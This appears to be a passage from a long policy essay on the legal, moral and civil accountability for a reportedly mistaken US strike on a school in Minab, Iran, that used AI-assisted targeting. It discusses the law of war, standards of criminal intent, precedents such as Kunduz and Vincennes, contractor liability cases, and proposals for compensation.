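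The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. It gives little guidance on Minab, because planners who took the school for a military building would have expected few civilian deaths. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) argues that the rule does not apply at all when an attack is based on a mistake. Just Security focuses instead on whether the planners took enough care over the facts behind their estimate.

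That question falls under the third rule, precautions in attack, which requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target and spare civilians. They must take "constant care" throughout planning and execution, so the duty did not end when the commander approved the strike. If someone saw the result of the first missile's hit and still had time to divert or cancel the second, failing to reassess could be a separate breach. If the crews had programmed the missiles in advance with no chance to reassess, investigators would have to ask why.

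The law also presumes that a school is civilian in case of doubt. This presumption only helps if someone has a doubt, which is a weakness in AI-assisted targeting. At Minab, the record reportedly listed the building as military and Maven raised no flag, so staff may never have had a doubt. The duty to verify is supposed to make up for this by requiring attackers to look for reasons to doubt.

### Which rules bind the United States

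The fullest version of these rules is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined it. In *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, Boothby (2026), a retired deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, nonetheless considers the treaty's main targeting rules binding on all three. Such rules bind as custom, meaning that states generally follow them and regard them as law.

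The Pentagon also gives its personnel authoritative legal guidance in its Law of War Manual. The manual can't release the United States from its obligations under treaties or customary international law, but it shapes what military lawyers tell commanders.

| Rule | Main text | What binds the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only military objectives | Protocol I, Articles 51 and 52 | Custom, reflected in the manual |
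| Presume that a school is civilian in case of doubt | Protocol I, Article 52(3) | The manual, with stronger wording since 2023 |
| Avoid excessive civilian harm | Protocol I, Articles 51 and 57 | Custom, reflected in the manual |
| Take feasible precautions | Protocol I, Article 57 | Custom, which the manual reads less strictly than some allies do |
| Ensure respect for the law of war | Geneva Conventions, Common Article 1 | Treaty |

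Defenders also have legal duties, and Boothby says that Iran appears to have clearly breached its obligation to protect its own civilians by placing the school so close to a base. That criticism is fair, but one side's breach does not release the other from its duty to verify targets.

### How much checking is feasible?

People can disagree about what "feasible" requires. The manual requires people to judge targets in good faith on "the information available to them at the time". Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, contrasts this with Australia, France, the Netherlands and Côte d'Ivoire, which read the duty as requiring accurate intelligence about protected sites before an attack. Kumar is the crisis advocacy director at Human Rights Watch, which has campaigned for a war-crimes investigation of the strike.

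The old label largely excuses whoever relied on it if "available" information means only what was in the target package, but it excuses very little if the term also covers what staff could easily have obtained. Kumar cites a Reuters finding that the school's years of online activity, including photographs of girls in uniform on its website, were easy to discover.

Boothby's position lies between the two. He warns that investigators must judge the planners on the information they had at the time. But he says that attackers are responsible for gathering all the relevant information they can beforehand, and that the long build-up to the war gave planners "every incentive and opportunity" to choose the first day's targets with great care. Just Security likewise says that the duty to do "everything feasible" is hard to reconcile with relying on a years-old record of a fixed building whose new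 use was visible in unclassified images.

Software that speeds up target selection does not by itself reduce the time for verification. If Maven saves staff three hours on a list, a commander can use those hours to check the targets or to add more. A commander who adds more can argue only weakly later that there was no time to check, at least when the target is a building that could be struck later.

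Better tools can raise the legal standard. It might be unreasonable to require a command to compare ten years of satellite images for 1,000 sites by hand, but the demand is much more reasonable if the command already has software that can do it. If Semafor's sources are right that staff could request such a comparison, Central Command would struggle to argue that the check was not feasible.

Feasibility also depends on rank. An analyst with minutes for each package can't postpone the strike or assign 20 more people to the list, but a senior commander may be able to do both. Kumar cites legal commentators who argue that the duty to obtain information can therefore extend to the highest levels of command.

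### When a breach becomes a crime

A strike can violate the law of war without being a war crime. Kumar notes that failing to take feasible precautions is not automatically a war crime. Amnesty International describes the apparent failure to take them at Minab as a serious breach of the law. In April, more than 100 US-based experts in international law said the strike had probably broken the law but could be a war crime only if those responsible had been reckless.

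The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), sets the strictest test. Under the statute, it is a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilian objects. An attacker who means to hit a particular building but honestly believes that soldiers use it does not meet that test. If the reported account of Minab is right, staff meant to hit the building but did not mean to hit a school. Just Security concludes that this falls "well short" of the threshold.

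Authorities disagree on whether recklessness can also be enough. A reckless person knows of a serious and unjustified risk and takes it anyway, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. In its 2003 judgment on the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts "willfully". The Red Cross takes the same view in its study of customary law. Kumar writes that for the US military, "willfully" generally means deliberately, so recklessness would not be enough.

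The precedents for the broader test also fit Minab imperfectly. Galić commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo, a city full of civilians. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese, another supporter of the broader test, gave the example of someone who shells a town knowing it will probably kill civilians. Neither situation resembles that of a planner who believed the building contained only military personnel.

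The difference between recklessness and negligence is especially important when people rely too much on software, because the more completely a person trusts it, the harder it is to convict that person of a war crime. If an officer knows that Maven does not check old records, suspects that a record is out of date and approves the target anyway, that could be reckless. An officer who sincerely believes that Maven has checked the record does not know of the risk, so the same approval is probably negligent at most.

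This is one way AI can produce a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs but no person meets the conditions for being held responsible. Crootof considers wilfulness the right standard for criminal liability, but says it leaves a loophole for accidents. Military law partly closes the gap because some of its offences require only negligence.

### What the UN mission concluded

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran accepts the broader test. The Human Rights Council created the mission in 2022, and the Bangladeshi jurist Sara Hossain chairs it. In its September report, the mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. That standard of proof is lower than a criminal conviction requires, and the report is not binding.

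The mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the base, with direct hits on the centre of the school, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the mission concluded the school building was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile or incidental damage from an attack on the base. The mission also found that the school was clearly identifiable and saw no evidence of military use.

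A claim of more than negligence is harder to support. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the mission's view that failing to update the intelligence and confirm the target went beyond negligence. The mission said the United States struck while "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

The reported facts do not show who knew of the risk. The analyst who noted the changes at the site in 2019 is not reported to have approved the strike, and the people who developed the target reportedly did not know that it was a school. The combined knowledge of different employees may show that an institution failed, but a court could convict someone of recklessness only if that person both knew of the risk and helped to bring about the attack. Two days after the mission published, Bloomberg reported the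 overreliance finding, which suggests that some staff did not recognise the risk at all.

Reuters also reports that the mission says the United States acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The published accounts of the Minab inquiry instead describe an old label on a building. If the mission is right, somebody may have looked at the site more recently than those accounts suggest, which would make the failure to notice a school harder to excuse.

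The word "indiscriminate" also fits poorly. It usually describes an attack that the attacker does not or cannot aim at a specific military objective, such as the shelling of a whole district, and a precise missile aimed at one building is almost the opposite. The mission's wording can be defended because the building was not in fact a military objective, but by that reasoning nearly any precise strike on a misidentified building could be called indiscriminate.

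Even lawyers critical of the war have doubts about the mission's case. In Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026), a writer who has "no doubt" that the United States committed war crimes in the conflict finds the mission's analysis unconvincing. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) says the mission could have said more to make its case.

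The United States did not answer the mission's June requests for information and meetings, so the mission had to infer what American staff knew. The State Department dismissed the mission's report, but the mission is hardly an ally of Tehran, since it also accuses Iran's authorities of crimes against humanity in that report.

The United States says its forces follow the law of armed conflict. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Hegseth and the White House press secretary have all said US forces would not deliberately target a school. Their denial addresses the charge of intentional attack, but not the charge that staff failed to take precautions or ignored a known risk. Human Rights Watch makes a similar point, arguing that the reported findings "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake".

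### The analyst, the officer and the commander

The Pentagon has not publicly identified anyone responsible for the strike, so the following cases involve three hypothetical people: an analyst who reviewed the record and did not correct it, an officer who approved the target package because the platform showed no warning, and the commander who set the pace. All three believed the building was military.

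| Route | Mental state needed | Analyst | Officer | Commander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War crime, strict test | Intent | No | No | No |
| War crime, broad test | Recklessness | Very unlikely | If the officer knew of a serious risk that the record was wrong | If the commander knew that staff were skipping essential checks |
| Command responsibility | Knew or should have known of subordinates' crimes | Does not apply | Only for the officer's own subordinates | Only if a subordinate committed a crime |
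| Dereliction of duty | Negligence | If in uniform and responsible for the record | Most plausible | If the commander neglected a specific duty |
| Administrative discipline | No criminal intent | Possible | Possible | Possible |

According to Just Security, dereliction of duty is the most realistic charge. Under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the US military's criminal code, a prosecutor must show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it, either through neglect or on purpose. The prosecutor does not have to show that anyone meant to hit a school.

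The outcome for the analyst may depend on employment status. Article 92 covers people in uniform, but many DIA employees are civilians, who would normally face workplace discipline instead. Military law also generally bars a trial for such an offence after five years, so prosecutors probably could not charge someone over a failure in 2019 alone. Failures in later reviews of the building would be easier to prosecute if a particular reviewer had a duty to correct the record.

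The case against the officer is stronger because US doctrine requires targeting staff to use current information and not accept an inherited label without checking it. Trusting Maven would not be a complete defence, since negligence depends on what a reasonable officer would have done. But if the officer had been taught that Maven detects outdated records, relying on it might have been reasonable. Training materials and user instructions could therefore matter more at a court-martial than the software's code.

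A military lawyer who reviewed the package might have a similar defence. Just Security notes that a legal review based on the old DIA label would not have revealed the error, and takes this as a sign of systemic failure. But the lawyer's defence would be weaker if the file showed the date of the evidence and the lawyer never asked about it.

The obvious way to hold a commander liable is command responsibility, which covers subordinates' crimes that the commander knew or should have known of and failed to prevent or punish. The Rome Statute applies the "should have known" standard to military commanders. Just Security doubts that command responsibility applies because it reads the statute as requiring knowledge or conscious disregard of clear information, but the conscious-disregard test is for civilian superiors.

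The lower standard probably makes no difference at Minab, because command responsibility requires an underlying crime. If the officer was only negligent, there may be no war crime for the commander to answer for. A prosecutor could try to show that the commander was personally reckless, but would have to decide whether to measure the risk for each building or for the whole target list. Suppose each record on a list of 1,000 targets has an independent 1 percent chance of being stale. The chance that at least one record is stale is then more than 99.99 percent.

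Seen that way, approving the whole list without further checks looks much more reckless than approving any one target on it. But a criminal court would normally examine the specific attack charged, and an outdated record does not always mean that civilians are present. The case against the commander would be much stronger if staff had warned that they had no time to check and the commander had ordered them to continue.

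Dereliction is also hard to prove against a commander for setting a fast pace, because commanders have wide discretion over how to fight. A prosecutor would need a more specific failure, such as ignoring a rule that required a check. Administrative discipline is more likely, because the military can remove or reprimand commanders without proving a crime.

### Kunduz and Kabul

Past cases suggest that even clear failures rarely lead to a trial. In October 2015, a US gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016) describes how the crew mistook the hospital for a building held by insurgents. The crew either had no list of protected sites on board or did not check it. Headquarters had a list that would have revealed the mistake but did not check the coordinates against it. Hospital staff called and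 texted the US military during the attack, but it stopped only after a substantial delay.

Central Command announced in April 2016 that 16 people, including a general, had faced disciplinary or administrative action. The measures included reprimands, removal from command and retraining. Nobody faced criminal charges. The military accepted that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but said the label "war crimes" was "typically reserved for intentional acts".

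That reasoning explains why nobody faced a war-crimes charge, but not why nobody faced a lesser charge such as dereliction, which does not require intent. Commanders had discretion to choose administrative measures instead, and they did. The military code has no list of war crimes, so prosecutors who want a more serious charge must use ordinary offences such as murder or manslaughter. Kumar quotes the former military lawyer Brian Cox, who compares applying those offences to targeting to forcing a square peg into a round hole.

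Before the US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, operators followed a car for hours because they believed its driver was working for the Islamic State. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker. An Air Force inspector general's review found that confirmation bias and poor communication contributed to the mistake, but that nobody broke the law. In December 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' recommendations and punished no one.

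The Kunduz strike led to discipline partly because investigators could identify a procedure and the people who had not followed it. Investigators of the Kabul strike described a series of honest misjudgements, which left nobody to charge. Minab would look more like Kunduz if a named officer skipped a required check. If the inquiry instead treats overreliance as a habit the whole staff shared, the result could resemble Kabul, even though the law allows stricter treatment.

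The Minab inquiry is administrative, so it can establish facts and recommend action but cannot convict anyone. Kumar writes that past administrative inquiries, from Belgrade in 1999 to the Syrian town of Baghuz in 2019, examined the rules of engagement without considering war crimes. Boothby says that if evidence of an offence emerges, investigators may have to pause the inquiry so that it does not prejudice a criminal or disciplinary case.

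### Which courts could hear a case?

A US court-martial is the most practical forum for service members. It can call American witnesses and use classified evidence, but the military would have to bring the charges. Federal prosecutors could instead use the War Crimes Act, which also covers civilian officials. According to Just Security, the act excludes liability for collateral damage and lawful attacks, and the crimes it lists include murder and intentionally causing serious injury. A mistaken strike would be hard to fit into either offence.

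The ICC does not have automatic jurisdiction, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined the Rome Statute. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory, including any committed by Americans. But that would also expose Iranian officials to prosecution, including for the killings of protesters that the UN mission describes, so Iran has a strong reason not to accept it. Even with jurisdiction, prosecutors would have to meet the Rome Statute's strict test of intent.

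The UN Security Council could refer the case to the ICC, but the United States could veto the referral. The advocacy group DAWN wants an emergency session of the General Assembly to get around that veto. The Assembly can condemn a strike or help to collect evidence, but it cannot give the ICC jurisdiction or convict anyone. The fact-finding mission cannot bring criminal cases either, as CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes, but prosecutors could use its findings.

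Iranian courts could claim jurisdiction because the strike happened in Iran, and some other countries allow their courts to try war crimes committed anywhere. These courts would usually need the suspect in custody, and senior officials may have immunity. For now, the courts most able to try the people involved are those of the United States, whose forces carried out the strike.

Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that this body of law is not suited to giving the public clear answers immediately after an attack. The Minab strike supports this argument, since months of reporting have established a great deal about the building but very little about what any particular person believed. A court would need the target package, messages among staff and training records to reliably tell an honest mistake from a reckless one.

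### Reparation without a guilty person

A state can be responsible for breaking international law even if no individual has committed a crime. If the United States failed to take feasible precautions at Minab, it would owe full reparation, which Kumar says includes compensation and rehabilitation. The UN mission has called on the United States to provide this reparation. In principle, families would not have to show which analyst or officer was at fault.

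Anyone seeking compensation would still have to show a breach. Under the US approach, an attack based on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful satisfies the rule of distinction, so the United States could argue that it owes nothing for an honest mistake. But Just Security argues that failing to verify the target would be a separate violation, and that a sincere but negligent belief does not make the strike lawful. The quality of the checks therefore matters for compensation as well as for criminal liability.

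The families also have no obvious court in which to sue. US law largely bars claims against the government for combat activities or injuries abroad. Iran could bring a claim on their behalf, but the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, can hear a case only if both countries consent. The United States ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and in 2018 it withdrew from the friendship treaty Iran had used to bring earlier cases.

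Voluntary payments, which the Pentagon calls ex gratia payments, are more common. The United States makes them without admitting wrongdoing, and they do not follow the international standard for full compensation. After the Kunduz strike, the US military paid about $6,000 for each person killed. After the Belgrade bombing, which killed three people and injured about 20, the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million to the victims and their families. That was far more per victim, which suggests that the amount can depend on diplomacy as much as on the harm.

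Crootof proposes a permanent mechanism to compensate civilians for accidents in war. It would suit AI-assisted strikes because families would not need to see classified software records or prove a guilty mind. It could also give militaries a reason to prevent mistakes, but only if the payments were large enough to affect their decisions. At the Kunduz rate of $6,000 per death, compensation for the 156 people killed at Minab, by the prosecutor's count, would total $936,000, less than the price of one Tomahawk missile.

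## Can responsibility reach the software's makers and those who set the rules?

The charges and reprimands that could follow the Minab strike apply to people who handled the target or commanded those who did, not to the company that built the software. They rarely reach the officials who decided how staff would use it. Yet the company or those officials may have influenced the mistake more than any one analyst did. Philosophers have debated since 2004 whether anyone can fairly be held responsible for harm that people do with AI. American courts have mostly dealt with the narrower question of whom victims can sue.

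### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias set out the basic argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally blame the maker if a machine does not work as specified, and the user if it does. Both judgements assume that someone could predict and control what the machine would do. A machine that learns weakens this assumption, because its behaviour depends on data in ways that neither the maker nor the user can foresee. If it then causes harm, Matthias argued, there may be nobody it is fair to blame.

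In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow considered who could be held responsible for deaths caused by weapons that choose their own targets. He argued that the programmers could not predict the choice, the commander did not make it, and punishing a machine is meaningless. Sparrow thinks a war can be fought justly only if someone is answerable for the deaths, so he concluded that using such weapons is wrong.

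Decision support differs from autonomous weapons because a person approves each strike. Sparrow excused the commander because the machine had picked the target, but at Minab people reportedly picked the building, approved the strike and fired. Matthias's point about unpredictable machines doesn't fit well either, because the reported failure involved an old database entry and a missing warning. Palantir knew, or could have known, whether Maven checked for old records, and Central Command could have asked.

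The argument is stronger for the parts of Maven that use machine learning. If an object-detection model labels a farm truck as a launcher, neither its developer nor the analyst may be able to explain why. But testers can measure how often this happens, and a commander who knows the error rate can decide whether to accept it. Someone can therefore still be responsible for the resulting strike, just as someone is responsible for shelling even though gunners can't predict exactly where each shell will land.

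A harder problem is that the person who approves a strike may have control but lack knowledge. Philosophers often deal with this by tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug without reading the label is to blame, but if the pharmacy mislabeled the bottle, most of the blame moves to the pharmacy. Likewise, an officer who could have asked what Maven checked but never did is partly responsible for not knowing, though less so if trainers had given the wrong answer.

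On the reported facts, particular people were probably morally responsible for the Minab strike, but outsiders can't identify them. The gap in legal responsibility is more serious, because an officer's sincere trust in the software can defeat a war-crimes charge even when that trust was careless.

### Commanders, or everyone involved?

One reply to the gap argument is that commanders are always responsible, because anyone who chooses to use a tool accepts the risk that it will fail. This view has practical advantages, since families and investigators know whom to ask and the commander can stop using a bad tool. But commanders who owe an explanation for every strike don't necessarily deserve blame for every mistake. Punishing a commander whom suppliers or trainers had misled would be unfair and would do nothing to stop them from misleading the next one.

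Marcus Schulzke offered a different reply to Sparrow in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013). Militaries already divide responsibility among ranks, and Schulzke would include developers and civilian leaders in that division. In Maven's case, designers would be responsible for what the platform checks and how clearly it shows what it has checked. Buyers would be responsible for testing it, and users for the checks they had the time and authority to make. Dividing responsibility this way suits Minab better than blaming the commander alone, because the reported causes involve several organisations over many years.

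Sharing responsibility can also leave no one accountable, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. The DIA could say that it had other priorities, Palantir that it built what the customer ordered, and the officer that they had been trained to trust the platform, and each excuse might be reasonable. The best protection is to assign duties beforehand. If a named office had a written duty to find old records, investigators could at least establish whether it had fulfilled that duty.

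### The moral crumple zone

Keeping a human in the loop is supposed to guarantee that someone is accountable. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites an IBM explainer that makes this case for AI in general. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how this can go wrong. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its designers.

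One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought the valve was closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only whether the controls had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame went to the operators, although the presidential commission also faulted their training and the design of the control room. Staff at Central Command who took a missing flag as proof of a sound record would have made a similar mistake. The software's designers could have guarded against it by showing on screen which checks the software had run.

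Elish's idea describes who tends to get blamed, but it doesn't prove that the operator did nothing wrong. A fair test is whether the operator had the information, time and authority to prevent the failure. By that test, the officer in the second Patriot shootdown looks like a crumple zone, because the Army had taught its crews to trust the system and had left the warnings out of their training. It is too early to say this of anyone involved in the Minab strike, because the Pentagon has not publicly blamed anyone by name.

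### Who the Pentagon and Anthropic hold responsible

Hegseth testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee that the military obeys the law, that people make the decisions and that AI "is not making lethal decisions". Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, also quotes a Pentagon official who said responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This is largely right as a description of the law. Commanders are responsible for their targeting decisions, and the law does not explicitly limit where in the process they may use AI.

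But Hegseth was denying that a machine ordered the strike, which few people allege about Minab. His answer does not address whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system involved. Gary Corn, a former lawyer for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that an investigation would examine that question.

The official's statement also leaves out the people who bought the software and told staff to use it. In January, Hegseth encouraged the military to become an "AI-first" force in a memorandum, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. In March, shortly after the Minab inquiry began, Deputy Secretary Feinberg secured Maven's place in the budget. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to accelerate AI-enabled decisions. An operator who relied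 heavily on Maven would have been doing roughly what the department's leaders wanted.

Anthropic's public position is similar to the Pentagon's. According to Amnesty International USA, Amodei said that the strike did not cross the company's red lines, whether or not Claude was involved, because a human had made the final call. This fits the limit on fully autonomous weapons that Anthropic fought for in its dispute with the Pentagon. Even severely misplaced trust in Claude would not violate that limit as long as a person approved the target.

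Amodei has said he does not know whether or how the military used Claude to choose targets, which is plausible because the model runs on classified networks. But a company that sells a model for such use can expect not to learn about many of its failures, and so can't fix them. Crootof thinks nobody should rely on private companies to prevent the misuse of military AI, because nearly all their incentives are to overstate what their products can do. Anthropic publicly warned that its model was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, which she regards as a rare exception.

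### What the Pentagon's rules require

Officials usually cite Directive 3000.09, a 2012 policy that the Pentagon revised in January 2023. It requires designers to build weapon systems that let the people in charge of them apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. Nobody has formally defined that phrase. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and the setting. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to concerns about accountability.

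The directive covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. A Tomahawk flying to coordinates that staff chose is probably semi-autonomous. Maven does not fire anything, so the directive may well have covered the missile that hit the school but not the software that helped prepare the target list. According to Just Security, it is unclear where AI that proposes courses of action to commanders would fall.

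This omission matters because one of the directive's requirements addresses the misunderstanding reported at Minab. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires the interface to show operators clearly what they need to do and "which actions the system will perform". If the same rule applied to decision support, designers would have to make clear whether the platform checks the age of a record. Investigators could then ask whether the designers had done so, instead of examining only what the user believed.

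Officials have also described the directive as stricter than it is. It sets conditions for autonomous weapons, which need no human approval for each attack, but does not ban them. Yet a Pentagon official told NOTUS that the department maintains in the directive that a human "has always been in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's AI chief, was franker in 2024 about whether a person could still be involved in every decision an autonomous system makes. "I don't think that's possible anymore," The Washington Times (2024) quoted him as saying. Martell still insisted that someone would always be accountable.

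The broader AI principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 do cover decision support. They require personnel to use appropriate judgement and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI, so at least on paper they extend to officials who buy and test software. However, they do not specify who answers for which failure or set a penalty, and they bind the department rather than its suppliers.

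These rules may soon change. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 directing the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09. The 90-day deadline fell on 3 September, but it is unclear whether a new version has been issued. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision and later co-wrote the experiments on automation bias, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the update but wanted Congress to require by law that humans make decisions on the use of force. A Senate defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". That would extend the phrase to decision support, though the bill does not explain what it means in practice.

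In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, the general guidance that staffs follow when they choose and review targets. The new version allows more use of AI in designating targets, according to a Bloomberg report based on internal documents and summarised by Amoussou (2026) in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. The Minab investigators sent their findings to Central Command the same month, but nothing public shows whether the doctrine's drafters knew of them. If the new doctrine calls for staff to rely on AI for particular steps, some responsibility for mistakes at those steps moves to the people who approved it. Families and outside lawyers can't judge how much without seeing the text.

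### Suing the makers

Families who want to hold a company liable for its software would normally sue for negligence or defective design. In the United States, two doctrines have usually defeated such suits against military suppliers. Courts based both on exceptions in the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for negligence.

The government contractor defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward. The Supreme Court held that federal law blocks such a suit if three conditions are met:

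1. The government approved precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of the dangers it knew about.

The defence rests on the idea that a supplier should not pay for a design choice the government made. It is much weaker if the specifications did not mention the disputed feature, or if the government bought a stock model. Palantir could use it if the Pentagon had considered a check for old records and decided against one. If the contract did not mention such a check, its absence would look more like Palantir's own choice.

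The other obstacle is the combatant activities exception, which keeps the government immune from claims arising from wartime combat. The leading case on weapons makers, the Ninth Circuit's *Koohi v. United States* (1992), arose from an attack by the US cruiser Vincennes. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from a joint civilian-military airport. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Relatives sued the government for negligence and the makers of the ship's Aegis air defence system for design defects.

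The judges rejected the argument that courts should not review military operations, but held that the government was immune. Although Congress had not declared war, they thought significant armed conflict was enough for immunity to apply. They gave three reasons: fear of lawsuits could make troops too cautious in battle, it made little sense to compensate only the victims of negligence when war harms so many innocent people, and few Americans would want to punish service members who had acted to save their own lives.

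These reasons are much less persuasive for a strike like Minab. The Vincennes crew had minutes to decide and believed they were under threat, while planners could have checked a fixed building long before the war. But the judges did not limit their ruling to hurried decisions. They wrote that the exception applies "whether those selecting the target act wisely or foolishly", so a suit against the government over Minab would almost certainly fail.

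The makers of Aegis had no immunity of their own, but the Ninth Circuit held that in wartime neither the military nor its contractors owe a duty of reasonable care to people against whom the military directs force. The court added in a footnote that if the crew had known the plane was civilian, there would have been no negligence claim against the makers. This is presumably because the deaths would not have resulted from a defect in Aegis. The makers therefore avoided liability whether or not the crew had made a mistake.

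The judges also relied on details that have no equivalent at Minab. They noted that the airliner had left a partly military airport, was flying near a combat zone and had not told the ship that it was civilian. The school had a website, painted walls and a sports field. A lawyer for the families could argue that *Koohi* does not apply to a building that was so easy to identify, though the broader statement about duty would be hard to overcome.

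Because of the immunity, the courts dismissed the case, and no trial established whether Aegis was defective. Writers still disagree about whether the system mislabelled the airliner or the crew ignored a correct reading, and a trial might have settled the question.

### What changed in April 2026

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) has made contractors' protection less certain. In 2016 a Taliban operative working for a Fluor subcontractor blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him as required. Winston Hencely, a soldier permanently disabled by the blast, sued Fluor. The lower courts threw out the case because it arose from combat activities.

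The justices voted six to three to revive the case. They held that a contractor is protected only for conduct the government ordered or authorised, and that working in a war zone is not enough by itself. They repeated an example from *Boyle*, in which the government orders an air conditioner of a certain capacity without specifying how to build it. A state-law duty to add a safety feature would not conflict with that order, so someone could sue if the feature were missing.

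Maven's missing check can be described in the same way. If the Pentagon asked for faster target lists and did not mention old records, Palantir could have met a duty to warn about them and still fulfilled its contract. Palantir would answer that the families were challenging a missile strike, which was the military's decision. Both descriptions are reasonable, and a court's choice between them could decide the case.

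The decision may also leave *Koohi* intact. Hencely was an American soldier on an American base, whereas *Koohi* concerned people the military had attacked. The majority did not mention *Koohi*, and neither does the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026), which lists rulings from the D.C. and Third Circuits among those that no longer stand. Congress could settle the matter by widening or narrowing contractors' protection.

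Even if the families got past these doctrines, they would have to prove that a warning would have stopped the strike. They would need the target package and Maven's logs, which the government could try to withhold as state secrets. Palantir would repeat that it was not responsible for the underlying data. A suit against Anthropic would be even weaker, because nobody has shown that Claude played any part in selecting the school. A suit against a maker is still unlikely to succeed, but its chances are probably better than they were before April.

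Crootof, writing the day after the decision, said that contractors are shielded from product liability and that taxpayers, troops and foreign civilians bear the consequences of defects. That claim is now too broad for suits over conduct the government did not authorise. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reports that contractors are preparing to rethink their approach to risk and pricing. Even if no family wins a case, the ruling could improve software if insurers start asking what a targeting platform does and does not check.

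### Payment without proof of fault

Crootof's own proposal avoids most of these obstacles by making the state pay. *War Torts* (2022) argues for an international system in which states would compensate civilians for harm in armed conflict, even when the attack was lawful. Domestic law already treats some dangerous activities this way. A company that demolishes buildings with explosives generally pays for damage to the neighbours even if it took every precaution, because it chose to impose the risk on them.

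International law has one clear precedent, a 1972 treaty that makes a state that launches a space object liable for any damage it causes on the ground, regardless of fault. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. But states accepted that rule for rare peacetime accidents, and they would be much more reluctant to accept open-ended liability for their wars.

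If a government had to pay for mistaken strikes even when no one was at fault, the software's makers would be affected only indirectly. The government would have reason to demand better software, and could write contracts that let it recover some of the money from a supplier.

The Vincennes case gives an idea of how much compensation can be. In 1996 the United States settled Iran's case at the International Court of Justice by agreeing to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians killed. Families received $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others. Even the lower rate is 25 times what the military paid for each death at Kunduz.

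Take the earlier estimate that checking 1,000 targets against a map would need 167 hours, and assume that each hour costs $100. The check would cost $16,700. If a mistake like Minab killed 156 people, the check would save money on average under these conditions:

| Payment per death | Total payment | Chance of preventing the mistake at which the check pays for itself |
|---|---|---|
| $6,000 (Kunduz) | $936,000 | 1.8% |
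| $150,000 (Vincennes, lower rate) | $23.4 million | 0.07% |

A military that values civilian lives would run the check without this calculation. The calculation matters for leaders who see civilian protection mainly as an expense, and it would influence them only if the money came from the Pentagon's budget rather than general government funds.

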